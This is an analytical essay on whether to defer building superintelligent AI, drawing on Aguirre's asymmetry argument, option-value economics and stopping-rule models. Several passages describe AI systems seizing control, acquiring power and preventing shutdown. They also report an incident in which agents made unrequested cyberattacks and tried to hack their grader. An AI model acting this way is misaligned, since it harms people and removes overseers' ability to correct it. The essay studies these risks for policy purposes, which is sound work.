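# Should later generations be allowed to build superintelligent AI once they judge that they can control it?

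## The question and the argument for waiting

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans, and human institutions, at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but several large companies are working towards one. Experts disagree about whether anybody could control it, and some of the people who think nobody could do so today want governments to prohibit building it. Some of them want a permanent ban, while others would leave the decision to later generations, who may better understand how to control superintelligence. This second group favours waiting because it keeps both options open, whereas a failed attempt at control may be irreversible.

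The comparison with institutions is the demanding part of the definition. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) suggests picturing, at minimum, a great many AI systems, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating extremely well. A government or company can usually manage one brilliant person, but it would have no such advantage over a system that outthinks its entire staff. Aguirre uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), in its full sense, for the level below superintelligence, where an AI does roughly all intellectual tasks at or above expert level without help. He expects AGI in this sense to lead to superintelligence because it could also do AI research.

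Control methods are the technical means people use to keep an AI system doing what they want and to stop it if they choose. For example, engineers could build chips that stop running a model unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. Computer scientists can already prove simple properties of short programs, and some hope to prove that a human can always shut down an AI system.

Alignment, the hardest of these control methods, means getting an AI system to have and act on the goals its makers intend. Developers train a system by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it scores well, rather than entering its goals directly, and nobody can determine its goals by inspecting those numbers. Aguirre divides the task into working out what people want, getting a system to act on it regularly, and getting the system to care about it instead of just behaving as if it did. He compares a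 system without that care to an employee who follows every order but has no commitment to the organisation. An outside observer would find it enormously difficult to tell that employee from a loyal one.

### Build, defer or never build

Governments and developers have three options. They can build superintelligence as soon as they are able to. They can defer, which means not building it now but leaving later generations free to build it. Or they can resolve never to build it.

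A deferral written into law is a conditional ban, which ends when stated conditions are met, however long that takes. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in 2025, calls for a ban of this kind. People who want superintelligence never to exist want a permanent ban instead. For its first years, a conditional ban would look like a permanent one, with the same limits on data centres and the same inspectors. It differs in having an exit condition, which specifies what must be true, and who must agree that it is true, before the ban ends.

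"Later generations" can also mean either people a decade or two from now or people centuries away, and an argument that succeeds for the short wait can fail for the long one. Most of the people who will be alive in a decade or two are alive already. Today's young researchers will be running the laboratories by then, and today's governments could plausibly still be enforcing whatever they agreed. A ban lasting centuries would have to survive many changes of government and probably some changes of constitution, and there would be far more time for a war or a plague to disrupt it. Most people alive now would still be there to enjoy whatever superintelligence brought after a fifteen-year wait, but none would be after three hundred years.

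### The state of affairs in late 2026

The question is timely at the end of 2026 because AI now does a growing share of the work of building AI, and the people in charge of that work have begun to say that it is going too fast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models, using a catchphrase that also appeared in an open letter by employees of AI companies. He gave two reasons. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked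 for (the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident) and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both agreed with Amodei. Two Anthropic researchers had just resigned, and one of them, Jacob Coxon, warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

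None of this amounts to deferral. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and he hoped to gain "an extra year or two", far less than a generation in either sense. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to spend the time on alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime. Musk's version was weaker still. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. But a withheld system still exists, and Aguirre warns that once a developer has built something at great expense, there will be enormous pressure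 to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is sincere, as Karpf is willing to grant for the sake of argument, one can still not want a competitor to judge when the competition is safe. Any plan to wait "until we can control it" faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to announce that we can.

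### Aguirre's argument from asymmetry

Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He set out the case for waiting in a 2024 essay, which he revised in March 2025. He starts from the claim that people will lose control of very capable AI if development continues on its present course, and he describes two ways this could happen.

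In one, the AI takes control. A competent system pursuing even a harmless-sounding goal has reason to acquire money and power and to prevent people from switching it off, because almost any goal is then easier to reach. In the other, people give control away. A chief executive whose rivals rely on AI advice has to rely on it too, and because the advice is consistently good, the human role shrinks to clicking "yes". Aguirre writes that people could eventually no more turn the systems off than they could now turn off the internet or capitalism.

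He then asks what people would give up by stopping short, and answers that it would be surprisingly little. He proposes that they build "Tool AI", which never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. These examples show that tools can do a great deal, without showing that they can do everything. Aguirre doesn't claim that they can, and he grants that cures for all diseases would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost".

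Suppose superintelligence does offer an enormous benefit that no tool can supply. If people wait until they can build it safely, "almost everyone" will still get that benefit, as Aguirre puts it; the exceptions are those who die before then. If people rush, they may lose everything, including the benefit. Building too early and waiting too long are both mistakes, but only waiting too long leaves anyone able to correct it.

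He opened and closed the 2024 version of the essay with the words "Not now, perhaps not ever". He gives different arguments for waiting to build superintelligent AI and for perhaps never building it.

Aguirre proposes a conditional ban for now. He would cap the computation used for any AI system at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total and 10^20 per second while it runs. Anything larger would stay prohibited until countries agreed to raise the cap, which they might do if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

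Aguirre bases the "perhaps not ever" half on a claim that nobody can control superintelligence at all. He compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. The company's bylaws might require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern could not understand what the company was doing or form any wish about most of it. Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle from control theory that, roughly, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He concludes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact".

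If that were true without exception, the exit condition could never be met, and the conditional ban would in effect be permanent. Aguirre leaves two possibilities open. In a footnote he concedes that the formal results are less thorough and less well vetted than results in pure mathematics, and he has some hope that a general intelligence built by totally different methods could have provable safety properties. Elsewhere he allows that people might one day decide the world is better left to the machines, if they were convinced that the machines would run it well and treat people well. That would mean deliberately giving up control, and it would require confidence in the machines' goals more than a way to overrule them.

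The asymmetry does not depend on the fern. Someone who thinks control is difficult but achievable can accept the case for waiting and reject the case for never building superintelligent AI. Most people who would leave the decision to later generations must think something like this, or there would be no point in leaving it to them.

### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument for waiting has five premises:

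1. A failed attempt to build superintelligence is irreversible.
2. Waiting keeps the choice open.
3. Later people will know more about control.
4. They will be able to tell when they know enough.
5. Waiting costs less than the risk it avoids.

The conclusion is that people now should defer. It no longer follows if any one of the five premises is removed.

If a failed attempt could be reversed, an early failure would be harmful but instructive. The sensible course would then be to try, see what broke and repair it, which is how engineers have made most machines safe.

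If instead waiting does not keep the choice open, the people who wait either suffer the catastrophe anyway, because a rival did not wait, or lose the ability to build through some other disaster. Aguirre wrote in 2024 of building later that "that option is always open to us". This may be too strong, since he himself expects limits on computation to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve.

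If later generations know no more about controlling superintelligent AI than people do today, waiting only passes the same risk on to them, with the same odds. The delay still has some value for the people who live during the extra years.

Knowing more would not be enough either. A generation can understand control far better than its grandparents did and still not know whether it understands enough. It might then wrongly judge its methods adequate and cause the disaster that its grandparents waited to avoid. Or it might never feel sure enough to build superintelligent AI, in which case no one would get the benefits that Aguirre says will still be there for "almost everyone".

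Finally, even if the first four premises hold, waiting could still do more harm than good. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, and if that progress needs the forbidden systems, then people will die in each year of delay who could have been saved. Aguirre expects few such deaths because he trusts that tools are enough to make this progress, so a reader who doubts this should expect more.

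A longer wait also helps premise 3 but hurts premise 2, because it allows more time both for learning about control and for accidents and cheating. But people won't learn how to control AI just by waiting. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of that time. He calls the models of 2026 an almost endless gold mine. That is evidence for premise 3 if the wait starts now, at least until researchers have learned what they can from today's models.

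### Why people who accept the first premise still build

The leaders of the companies building advanced AI mostly accept the first premise, or something close to it. Aguirre notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and he borrows Altman's phrase "lights out for all of us" to describe the outcome of rushing. In a January 2026 essay, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei called disaster plausible but not inevitable, and included AI itself seizing power among the possible disasters.

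People can believe that a failure would be irreversible and continue development without contradicting themselves. Irreversibility makes a failure worse, but it doesn't determine how likely the failure is or what the alternatives are. Death is irreversible, yet many people take small risks of it every day for modest rewards.

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that developers can build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states counts against premise 2, since if only one side waits, it gives the choice to the other side instead of keeping it open. The benefits count against premise 5. So does the belief in safe building, because waiting avoids little if the risk of failure is low. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop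 if it came to believe that safe building was impossible. He and Aguirre therefore disagree on this point largely about the size of the build risk, meaning the chance that an attempt ends in irreversible loss.

He also objects to picturing the attempt as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he says the odds depend on how carefully people build. But Aguirre's argument doesn't require fixed odds either, since the purpose of waiting is to improve them. Both men think people can change the risk, but they disagree about whether careful building or waiting changes it more. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make the danger of superintelligence widely known, has since made a case for moving sooner for the sake of people alive today. His argument is also more about the odds and tradeoffs than about whether a failure would be final.

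The first premise applies only to systems capable enough to stop people from correcting the mistake. Some failures of today's systems are reversible. By Amodei's account, the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He fears that in the following 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but societies could probably recover even from that. Nobody knows at what level of capability systems could prevent correction. Aguirre therefore thinks it dangerous to develop a system first and decide afterwards whether it is unsafe. Developers who learn by trial and error are assuming that they have not yet reached that level.

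### Three losses that nothing can undo

The asymmetry is easy to overstate, because waiting can also lead to an irreversible loss, an outcome such as extinction or the lasting loss of human control that no later decision can undo. The argument for waiting is about only one such loss, in which somebody with permission builds superintelligence, the control methods fail, and people never regain control. Two others can happen while everybody waits.

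One way waiting could fail is through a catastrophe in the meantime. A nuclear war or an engineered plague might kill everyone, or leave survivors too few and too poor ever to take up the question again. Or a government might secretly build superintelligence despite the ban and lose control of it. That would be a failure of waiting, even though it would be just as deadly for its victims as a failed authorised attempt. If every AI disaster is counted as a risk of rushing, waiting will look nearly free of risk simply because of how the disasters were classified. The background risk is the chance per year of losing everything, or the ability to choose, from causes other than an authorised attempt. People would face this risk for as long as the wait lasts.

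The remaining loss is a ban that nobody can ever lift. It would be easy to miss because no one would die, humans would stay in charge, and it wouldn't happen on any particular day. A few generations on, people might find that the agency enforcing the ban had become too strong to overrule, or that a rule requiring every country's consent had given each one a permanent veto. How much this matters depends on what superintelligence would have been worth. Someone who expects it to end disease and poverty would consider the loss as great as the others, while someone convinced by the comparison with the fern would hardly consider it a loss at all.

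## What keeping the choice open is worth, and when to stop waiting

In the 1970s, economists writing about land use explained why keeping a choice open can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knew how much people would come to value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Sparing the forests would keep the choice open, because the government could still build the road ten years later but could not bring back old forests it had destroyed.

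Suppose that in ten years officials will know much better what the forest is worth. If they wait, they can use that knowledge to decide whether to build the road, which they can't do if they have already built it. The comparison should therefore count this as an added benefit of waiting. Officials leave it out when they simply weigh the road's benefits against the average of what the forest might be worth. Henry proved that planners who work this way choose the irreversible act too often.

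Economists call the extra credit quasi-option value. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. More exactly, it is the value of waiting when people will learn something in the meantime and can act on it, minus the value of waiting when they will have to decide later using only what they know today.

Quasi-option value is different from caution. Cautious people prefer a sure 45 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, and they would still prefer it if nobody could ever learn more about the odds. Quasi-option value exists even for people who are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome and would take the gamble. However frightening the gamble is, this value is zero unless the outcome is uncertain, the act can't be undone, and more information is on its way.

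The result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that some of the conclusions need modifying when people can develop a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to consume less in one period in order to consume more in another. Building superintelligence is closer to all-or-nothing than most investments, although the systems that lead up to it are developed gradually.

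Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning", and the assumption matters a great deal for AI. If people could learn what a road does to a forest only by building roads through forests, a government would learn nothing by waiting.

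### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A future with a good superintelligence is worth 100, a future without superintelligence 40, and a catastrophe 0. An attempt to build superintelligence succeeds 97% of the time if today's control methods are sound and 20% of the time if they are unsound. Nobody knows which they are, but there is a 60% chance that they are sound.

| | If methods are sound (60%) | If methods are unsound (40%) | Average |
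|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 97 | 20 | 66.2 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait, find out which, then decide | 97 | 40 | 74.2 |

Building without knowing whether the methods are sound has an expected value of 66.2, much better than the 40 from never building. Waiting to find out raises the expected value to 74.2. The whole gain comes from the cases in which the methods are unsound and people learn this in time to keep the 40 by not building. If they waited and learned nothing, they would face the same choice as today and build, with an expected value of 66.2. The quasi-option value, which is the gain from what they learn by waiting, is therefore 74.2 minus 66.2, or 8 points.

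The comparison so far assumes that waiting carries no risk. If there is some chance that people lose everything while they wait, waiting is still better than building now as long as that chance is below 10.8%, because reducing the value of waiting, 74.2, by 10.8% gives 66.2, the value of building now. Over a thirty-year wait, that limit works out to a background risk of about 0.38% a year. The yearly limit is about twice as high for a fifteen-year wait, and only about 0.04% for a wait of three hundred years.

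Quasi-option value doesn't disappear when people pass the break-even point. If the chance of losing everything during the wait is 15%, waiting is worth 63.1 with learning and 56.3 without it, so the quasi-option value is still 6.8. But building now is worth 66.2, so people should build. A positive quasi-option value is a reason to wait, but an advocate of deferral still has to compare it with the dangers of waiting.

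There is no case for waiting if nobody learns anything. Waiting is then worth 66.2 at best, and less if there is any background risk. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that delaying can be better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later, or expect the act itself to turn out better. In an intermediate case, where thirty years of research has an even chance of settling whether the methods are sound, waiting is worth 70.2 and people can tolerate only about 0.2% background risk a year. Someone who halves their confidence in the research should roughly halve the background risk they accept while it goes on.

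The worth of a future without superintelligence matters just as much. Aguirre, who expects tools to supply most of what people want, would presumably put it well above 40. At 70, never building is better than building without knowing whether control works. Waiting to find out is worth 86.2, and it remains better than building now unless the background risk reaches almost 0.9% a year for thirty years. At 10 or 98, finding out would be useless because the answer wouldn't change the choice. At 10, people would build either way, since even unsound methods give an attempt an average worth of 20. At 98, nobody should build even with sound methods.

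### When to stop waiting

In the example, people learn the answer all at once. Research is at least as likely to lower the build risk gradually, and then somebody has to decide when it is low enough.

Call the build risk r, and suppose that research cuts it by a steady proportion k each year. With k at 5%, each year removes about a twentieth of whatever risk is left. Let h be the background risk. People who build after t years get a good superintelligence only if nothing has destroyed them first and the attempt then succeeds. The chance of both is

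exp(−ht) × (1 − r)

where exp(−ht) is the chance of getting through t years. Waiting one more year cuts the build risk by about k × r. It also exposes everyone to another year of background risk, which costs about h × (1 − r), since a disaster in the meantime takes away a success only where there would have been one. People should keep waiting while the gain is larger than the cost. The two are equal, and the wait should end, when

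r = h / (h + k).

Suppose the build risk starts at 30% and the background risk is 0.2% a year. (Estimates of the real background risk come later.) If k is 5%, the first year of waiting cuts the build risk by about 1.5 percentage points, and the background risk offsets only 0.14 points of that gain, so waiting is clearly worth it. After 41 years, the build risk is down to 3.8%. The background risk would then offset the entire 0.19-point gain from waiting another year, so people should build. The table gives the results for other speeds of research.

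| Yearly fall in build risk (k) | Best wait | Build risk at that time | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 years | 2.0% | 93% |
| 5% | 41 years | 3.8% | 89% |
| 1% | 59 years | 16.7% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 10 years | 28.6% | 70% |

The best wait is short when research is fast, because the risk soon gets so low that there is little left to remove, and also when research is very slow, because each year removes too little risk to justify the danger of waiting. The longest wait, about 63 years, comes when k is about 1.4%. If k is below about 0.47%, people should build at once. In the last row they should wait ten years, but this raises their chance of success only from 70% to 70.05%. Under this rule, anyone who thinks later generations would learn very little has no reason to wait for them.

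The best wait also depends on whose background risk goes into the formula. A government that fears losing a war may put its own chance of ruin at 2% a year. With k at 5%, it would want to build after about one year, at a build risk of 28.6%, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait another forty years. Progress on control can therefore be dangerous if it lowers the risk enough to tempt a frightened government to build, but not enough to make building worthwhile for everyone else.

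Impatience shortens the wait in the same way as background risk. If people value a good outcome 1% less for each year it is late, the effect is the same as raising h to 1.2%. The wait then falls from 41 years to about nine, ending when the build risk is 19%. Much of the disagreement about timing could therefore come from differences in how much people mind delay, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

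This model leaves out a good deal. Nobody can measure r directly, and a generation that misjudges it will build too early or too late. How people could judge it is a separate question. The rate k depends on what people do during the wait. If the ban also stops the research, k is zero and the years are wasted. Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove. If research can never bring it below 10%, the best choice with k at 5% is to wait 35 years and then build at a risk of 13.5%, most of which no further research could remove.

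The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence permanently ends the background risk and that nobody builds one without permission. It gives no weight to deaths from old age in the meantime, which are the main subject of Bostrom's timing models.

The rule's worst fault is that it gives no value to a world that never builds superintelligence. If k is zero, the rule is to build today at a 30% risk, or even 99%, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy everyone and any gamble is better than certain loss. Someone who accepts Aguirre's comparison with the fern would rightly find this absurd, because people without superintelligence could live good lives for a very long time and might find other ways to make their world safer. The rule is useful for deciding how long to keep improving the odds, once people have agreed that the attempt is worth making.

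### The wait that never ends

Suppose that people make the wait perfectly safe. With h at zero, the stopping point h / (h + k) is also zero, and a risk that falls by a fixed proportion each year never reaches zero. If the build risk fell 5% a year, it would be 0.2% after a hundred years and about one in 70,000 after two hundred. Each generation could truthfully say that the next would have better odds, so each would defer and nobody would ever build, which is the worst result the model allows.

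Philosophers have known this puzzle for decades. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints a version that John Pollock published in 1983, about a bottle of wine that gets better forever. Whatever day the owner picks to drink it, the next day would be better, but if the owner keeps waiting, the wine is never drunk. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, found the same problem in philanthropy, where someone who wants to do the most good can face an endless series of better options with no best one. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* describes a donor who thinks that happiness next century matters as much as happiness today, and who tells the executors of a trust to invest the money until it will do as much good as possible. As long as the money keeps growing, the executors never spend it.

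Deferring superintelligence is more like the charitable trust than the wine, because the waiting passes to people who didn't start it. Pollock's drinker will notice getting old, which is a reason to stop waiting. The trust's executors can retire and hand the same instruction to successors who will have no more reason to stop than they had.

An obvious solution to the puzzle is that waiting is never perfectly safe, and any background risk above zero gives the rule a stopping point. At 0.01% a year, with k still at 5%, people should build after about a hundred years, and each further tenfold cut in background risk adds about 46 years. This works mathematically, but it is odd to rely on in practice, because the better people get at protecting themselves, the longer those who want superintelligence have to go without it.

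Impatience also gives people a reason to stop waiting, since discounting the future at any rate works like a background risk. But many people want to leave this decision to later generations because they think those generations count as much as their own, so they can't easily discount them to get a stopping date. They could instead accept a smaller loss from waiting, which is that if the good future has an end, each year of delay uses up part of it. For a future of a billion years, the loss is a billionth a year, and even that is enough to make people stop waiting after about 330 years.

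A different proposal is to stop looking for the best date and settle for one that is good enough, such as the day the build risk falls below 1%. If the risk fell by 5% a year, people would reach this in 68 years. They could then cut the risk to 0.5% by waiting another 14 years, and they should do so if waiting really had no downside.

Settling for good enough is still much more sensible here than with Pollock's wine. The wine can improve without limit, so an owner who opens it on any given day may be giving up something enormous. The chance of success can't go above 100%, so when the build risk is 1%, further waiting can add at most one percentage point. Almost any loss from delay that was left out of the model would be bigger than that. A generation can stop waiting once it is confident that it would lose more than it could still gain, even if it doesn't know exactly how much it would lose.

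The founders of a ban could also set the stopping point themselves, just as the donor could have named a date for the executors to spend the money. But the founders know less about the risk than anyone who comes after them, so they are badly placed to choose the figure, and their successors could change it. Putting a figure in the law would still help, because it would replace an open-ended test with one that people can pass. If the ban ends only when further delay would no longer make the attempt safer, it is permanent in practice, even if everyone who voted for it expected it to end.

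### How much risk to accept when waiting can do no more

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether to take the gamble at all, which the stopping rule doesn't cover. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. How long to keep using it depends on how much people value their lives compared with more consumption. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

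If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, then 10% growth is ten times the risk, which is above the threshold of six, so people should start. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, which economists call log utility, people should run the AI for 40 years, grow 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off as people get richer, as in Jones's middle case, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, they shouldn't start in either case. Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up", and the results are so sensitive to them that any policy recommendation based on the model depends on the recommender's own guess about the risk.

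In a second model, people take the whole risk at once, which is closer to the choice about superintelligence. Jones calculates that if wellbeing levels off as consumption rises, the highest risk worth accepting is 4.9% in the middle case and 1.9% if wellbeing levels off faster. Even infinite consumption raises these figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because a person who already has nearly everything gains little from having more.

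Longer lives change the result far more. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for about 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29% in the middle case and 26.5% in the other. A lower death rate and a lower extinction risk both reduce the chance of dying in a given year, so extra years don't lose value as extra money does. Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero because there is more to lose. If it also halves the death rate, Jones gets a figure above 90% in one case, partly because the population in his model then grows faster forever. He gets 50% in a simpler example without that feature.

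Compared with these results, the worked example was generous to building. It valued a future without superintelligence at 40 and a good future with it at 100, which means accepting any risk up to 60%. Jones's limit of 4.9% implies that a future without advanced AI is worth about 95. At that value, building without knowing whether the methods are sound is still worth 66.2, waiting to find out is worth 96.2, and building with sound methods is worth only two points more than never building. A person who thinks superintelligence would mainly make people richer should therefore be willing to wait a long time. Someone who expects it to give people another century of life has a much stronger reason to want it sooner.

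Nobody in Jones's model learns anything or makes AI safer. He acknowledges this, and suggests that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further and only then apply calculations like his. People would then need one rule for when to stop reducing the risk and another for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, written for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and time), adds pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025 its author corrected a code error that had made it miss the best answers. With the new code, some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also counts a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think extinction is worse than that should accept less risk than he calculates.

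### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Other economists have focused on learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. In the model, there is a 20% chance that the technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the disaster takes twenty years to appear on average, the damage in each sector using the technology is between one and five times what that sector produces, and half of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. On these figures, after twenty years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

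In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan is to adopt slowly at first, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Adoption across every sector should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because the model assumes that it can do more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the total gain in the distant future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it. The model's planner is risk-neutral, so these long delays come from quasi-option value, the value of learning more before committing, rather than from risk aversion.

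Companies in the model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. This supports Karpf's objection to letting a competitor judge when the competition is safe.

But people in this model learn about the danger just by letting time pass. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, and defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation or cheating in schools, but much less so for superintelligence. If nobody builds a superintelligence for twenty years, the absence of a disaster is no evidence that the first one will be safe.

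Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, drops this assumption and finds a reason to adopt AI faster. In his model, people discover a harm only by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 3 in each if it proves harmful, and that people can withdraw it after the first period. If they couldn't learn from the first period whether AI was harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm was below a third. If they can, they should adopt it whenever that chance is below a half, because they can stop after one period if it is harmful.

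If nobody can reverse the adoption of AI, people who are optimistic about it should slow down, so that they aren't stuck with it if they turn out to be wrong. Pessimists may have reason to adopt a little more than they otherwise would, because a small trial could show them that their pessimism was mistaken. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is a good one for these, because a regulator who bans a chatbot until it is proven harmless may never find out what it does.

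The advice to pessimists doesn't apply well to superintelligence. It works in the model because a trial a tenth of the size does a tenth of the damage, but a single superintelligence that escapes control could do all of the damage. Gans has a strong case for continuing to use and study weaker systems, whose failures are survivable and informative. Amodei makes a similar argument when he calls today's models a gold mine for alignment research, and someone can accept it while wanting to stop short of superintelligence.

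One response is to test a system under restrictions before deciding whether to release it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each developer expects. For an ordinary product, a trial provides most of the benefit of learning by doing with little danger. But the regulator must still be able to withdraw the system when the trial ends, and a trial of a superintelligence would be meant to find out whether people can do that.

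Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In their model, a developer can raise a technology to a higher level, which reveals more about it but can't be undone, or hold it at its current level and learn as time passes. The developer may know more than the regulator, and cares less than the regulator does about harm to everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator preparing for the worst case can do no better than to work out how fast it would raise the technology itself and forbid anyone to go faster. As new information comes in, this limit rises or stays put. A developer who goes slower than the limit does so because it may learn something bad later. That bad news would hurt society even more than the developer, so society gains from the developer's hesitation.

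They also prove that, of all the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. That is an advantage over a fixed date or a fixed level of risk, which later officials might want to change once it became inconvenient. The same kind of limit remains the best policy in an extension where waiting also gives people time to make the technology less harmful, as it does in the stopping rule.

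For AI this suggests a middle course between building superintelligence now and freezing all development. Developers could keep making their systems more capable, but slowly, with a regulator who allows each step only once people have learned enough from the last one. The speed limits that Amodei proposed in November take a similar approach. But the regulator can't work out from the mathematics which step is the dangerous one. If people lose the ability to correct a system above some level of capability, they can't use what they learn by crossing that level. The limit therefore has to stay below it until weaker systems and further research have reduced the build risk enough. Since nobody knows where that level is, a regulator who wants to keep the choice open would have to set the limit some way below the best guess, and give up whatever people would have learned from the last few safe steps.

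## Whether later generations would understand control better

Under the stopping rule, the case for waiting depends on k, the share of the build risk that research removes each year. If nobody works on control in the meantime, k is zero.

Premise 3 therefore depends on someone doing useful work during the wait. People could develop a theory of control, experiment on existing AI models, have AI systems do the research, or use biotechnology to make researchers more intelligent. A ban strict enough to prevent superintelligence could also obstruct some of this work.

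### Theory and experiments on today's models

Theoretical research needs mathematicians and computer scientists but very little computing power. A useful theory would have to explain how training gives a system its goals, well enough to predict the goals of a system that nobody has built. Nobody knows how long this would take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call alignment research a young field that has made little progress. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want governments to prepare for one that could last decades.

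Theorists can also be wrong for a long time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could test it safely. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that alignment researchers often can't, because the decisive test of a theory about superintelligence might itself be a disaster. They add that a field can become less reliable over time. A later generation could therefore inherit a large body of theory and still not know whether most of it was right.

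Experiments on existing models provide some of the missing tests. MIRI's proposed agreement would let people keep running these models, carry out small training runs without permission, and carry out medium-sized ones under supervision. But inspectors would check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods, and the agreement would restrict research into better AI algorithms. A new way of training a model to be honest would fall under these rules, so alignment researchers would often have to persuade an inspector that their work was harmless.

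Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people who study today's models will understand them partially long before they understand them fully (*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). They think a partial understanding would let people build much more efficient AI systems but not align them. If this is right, some of the most informative experiments are also the ones that a ban has most reason to forbid. Governments could confine those experiments to a few secure laboratories, but then fewer people would work on the problem.

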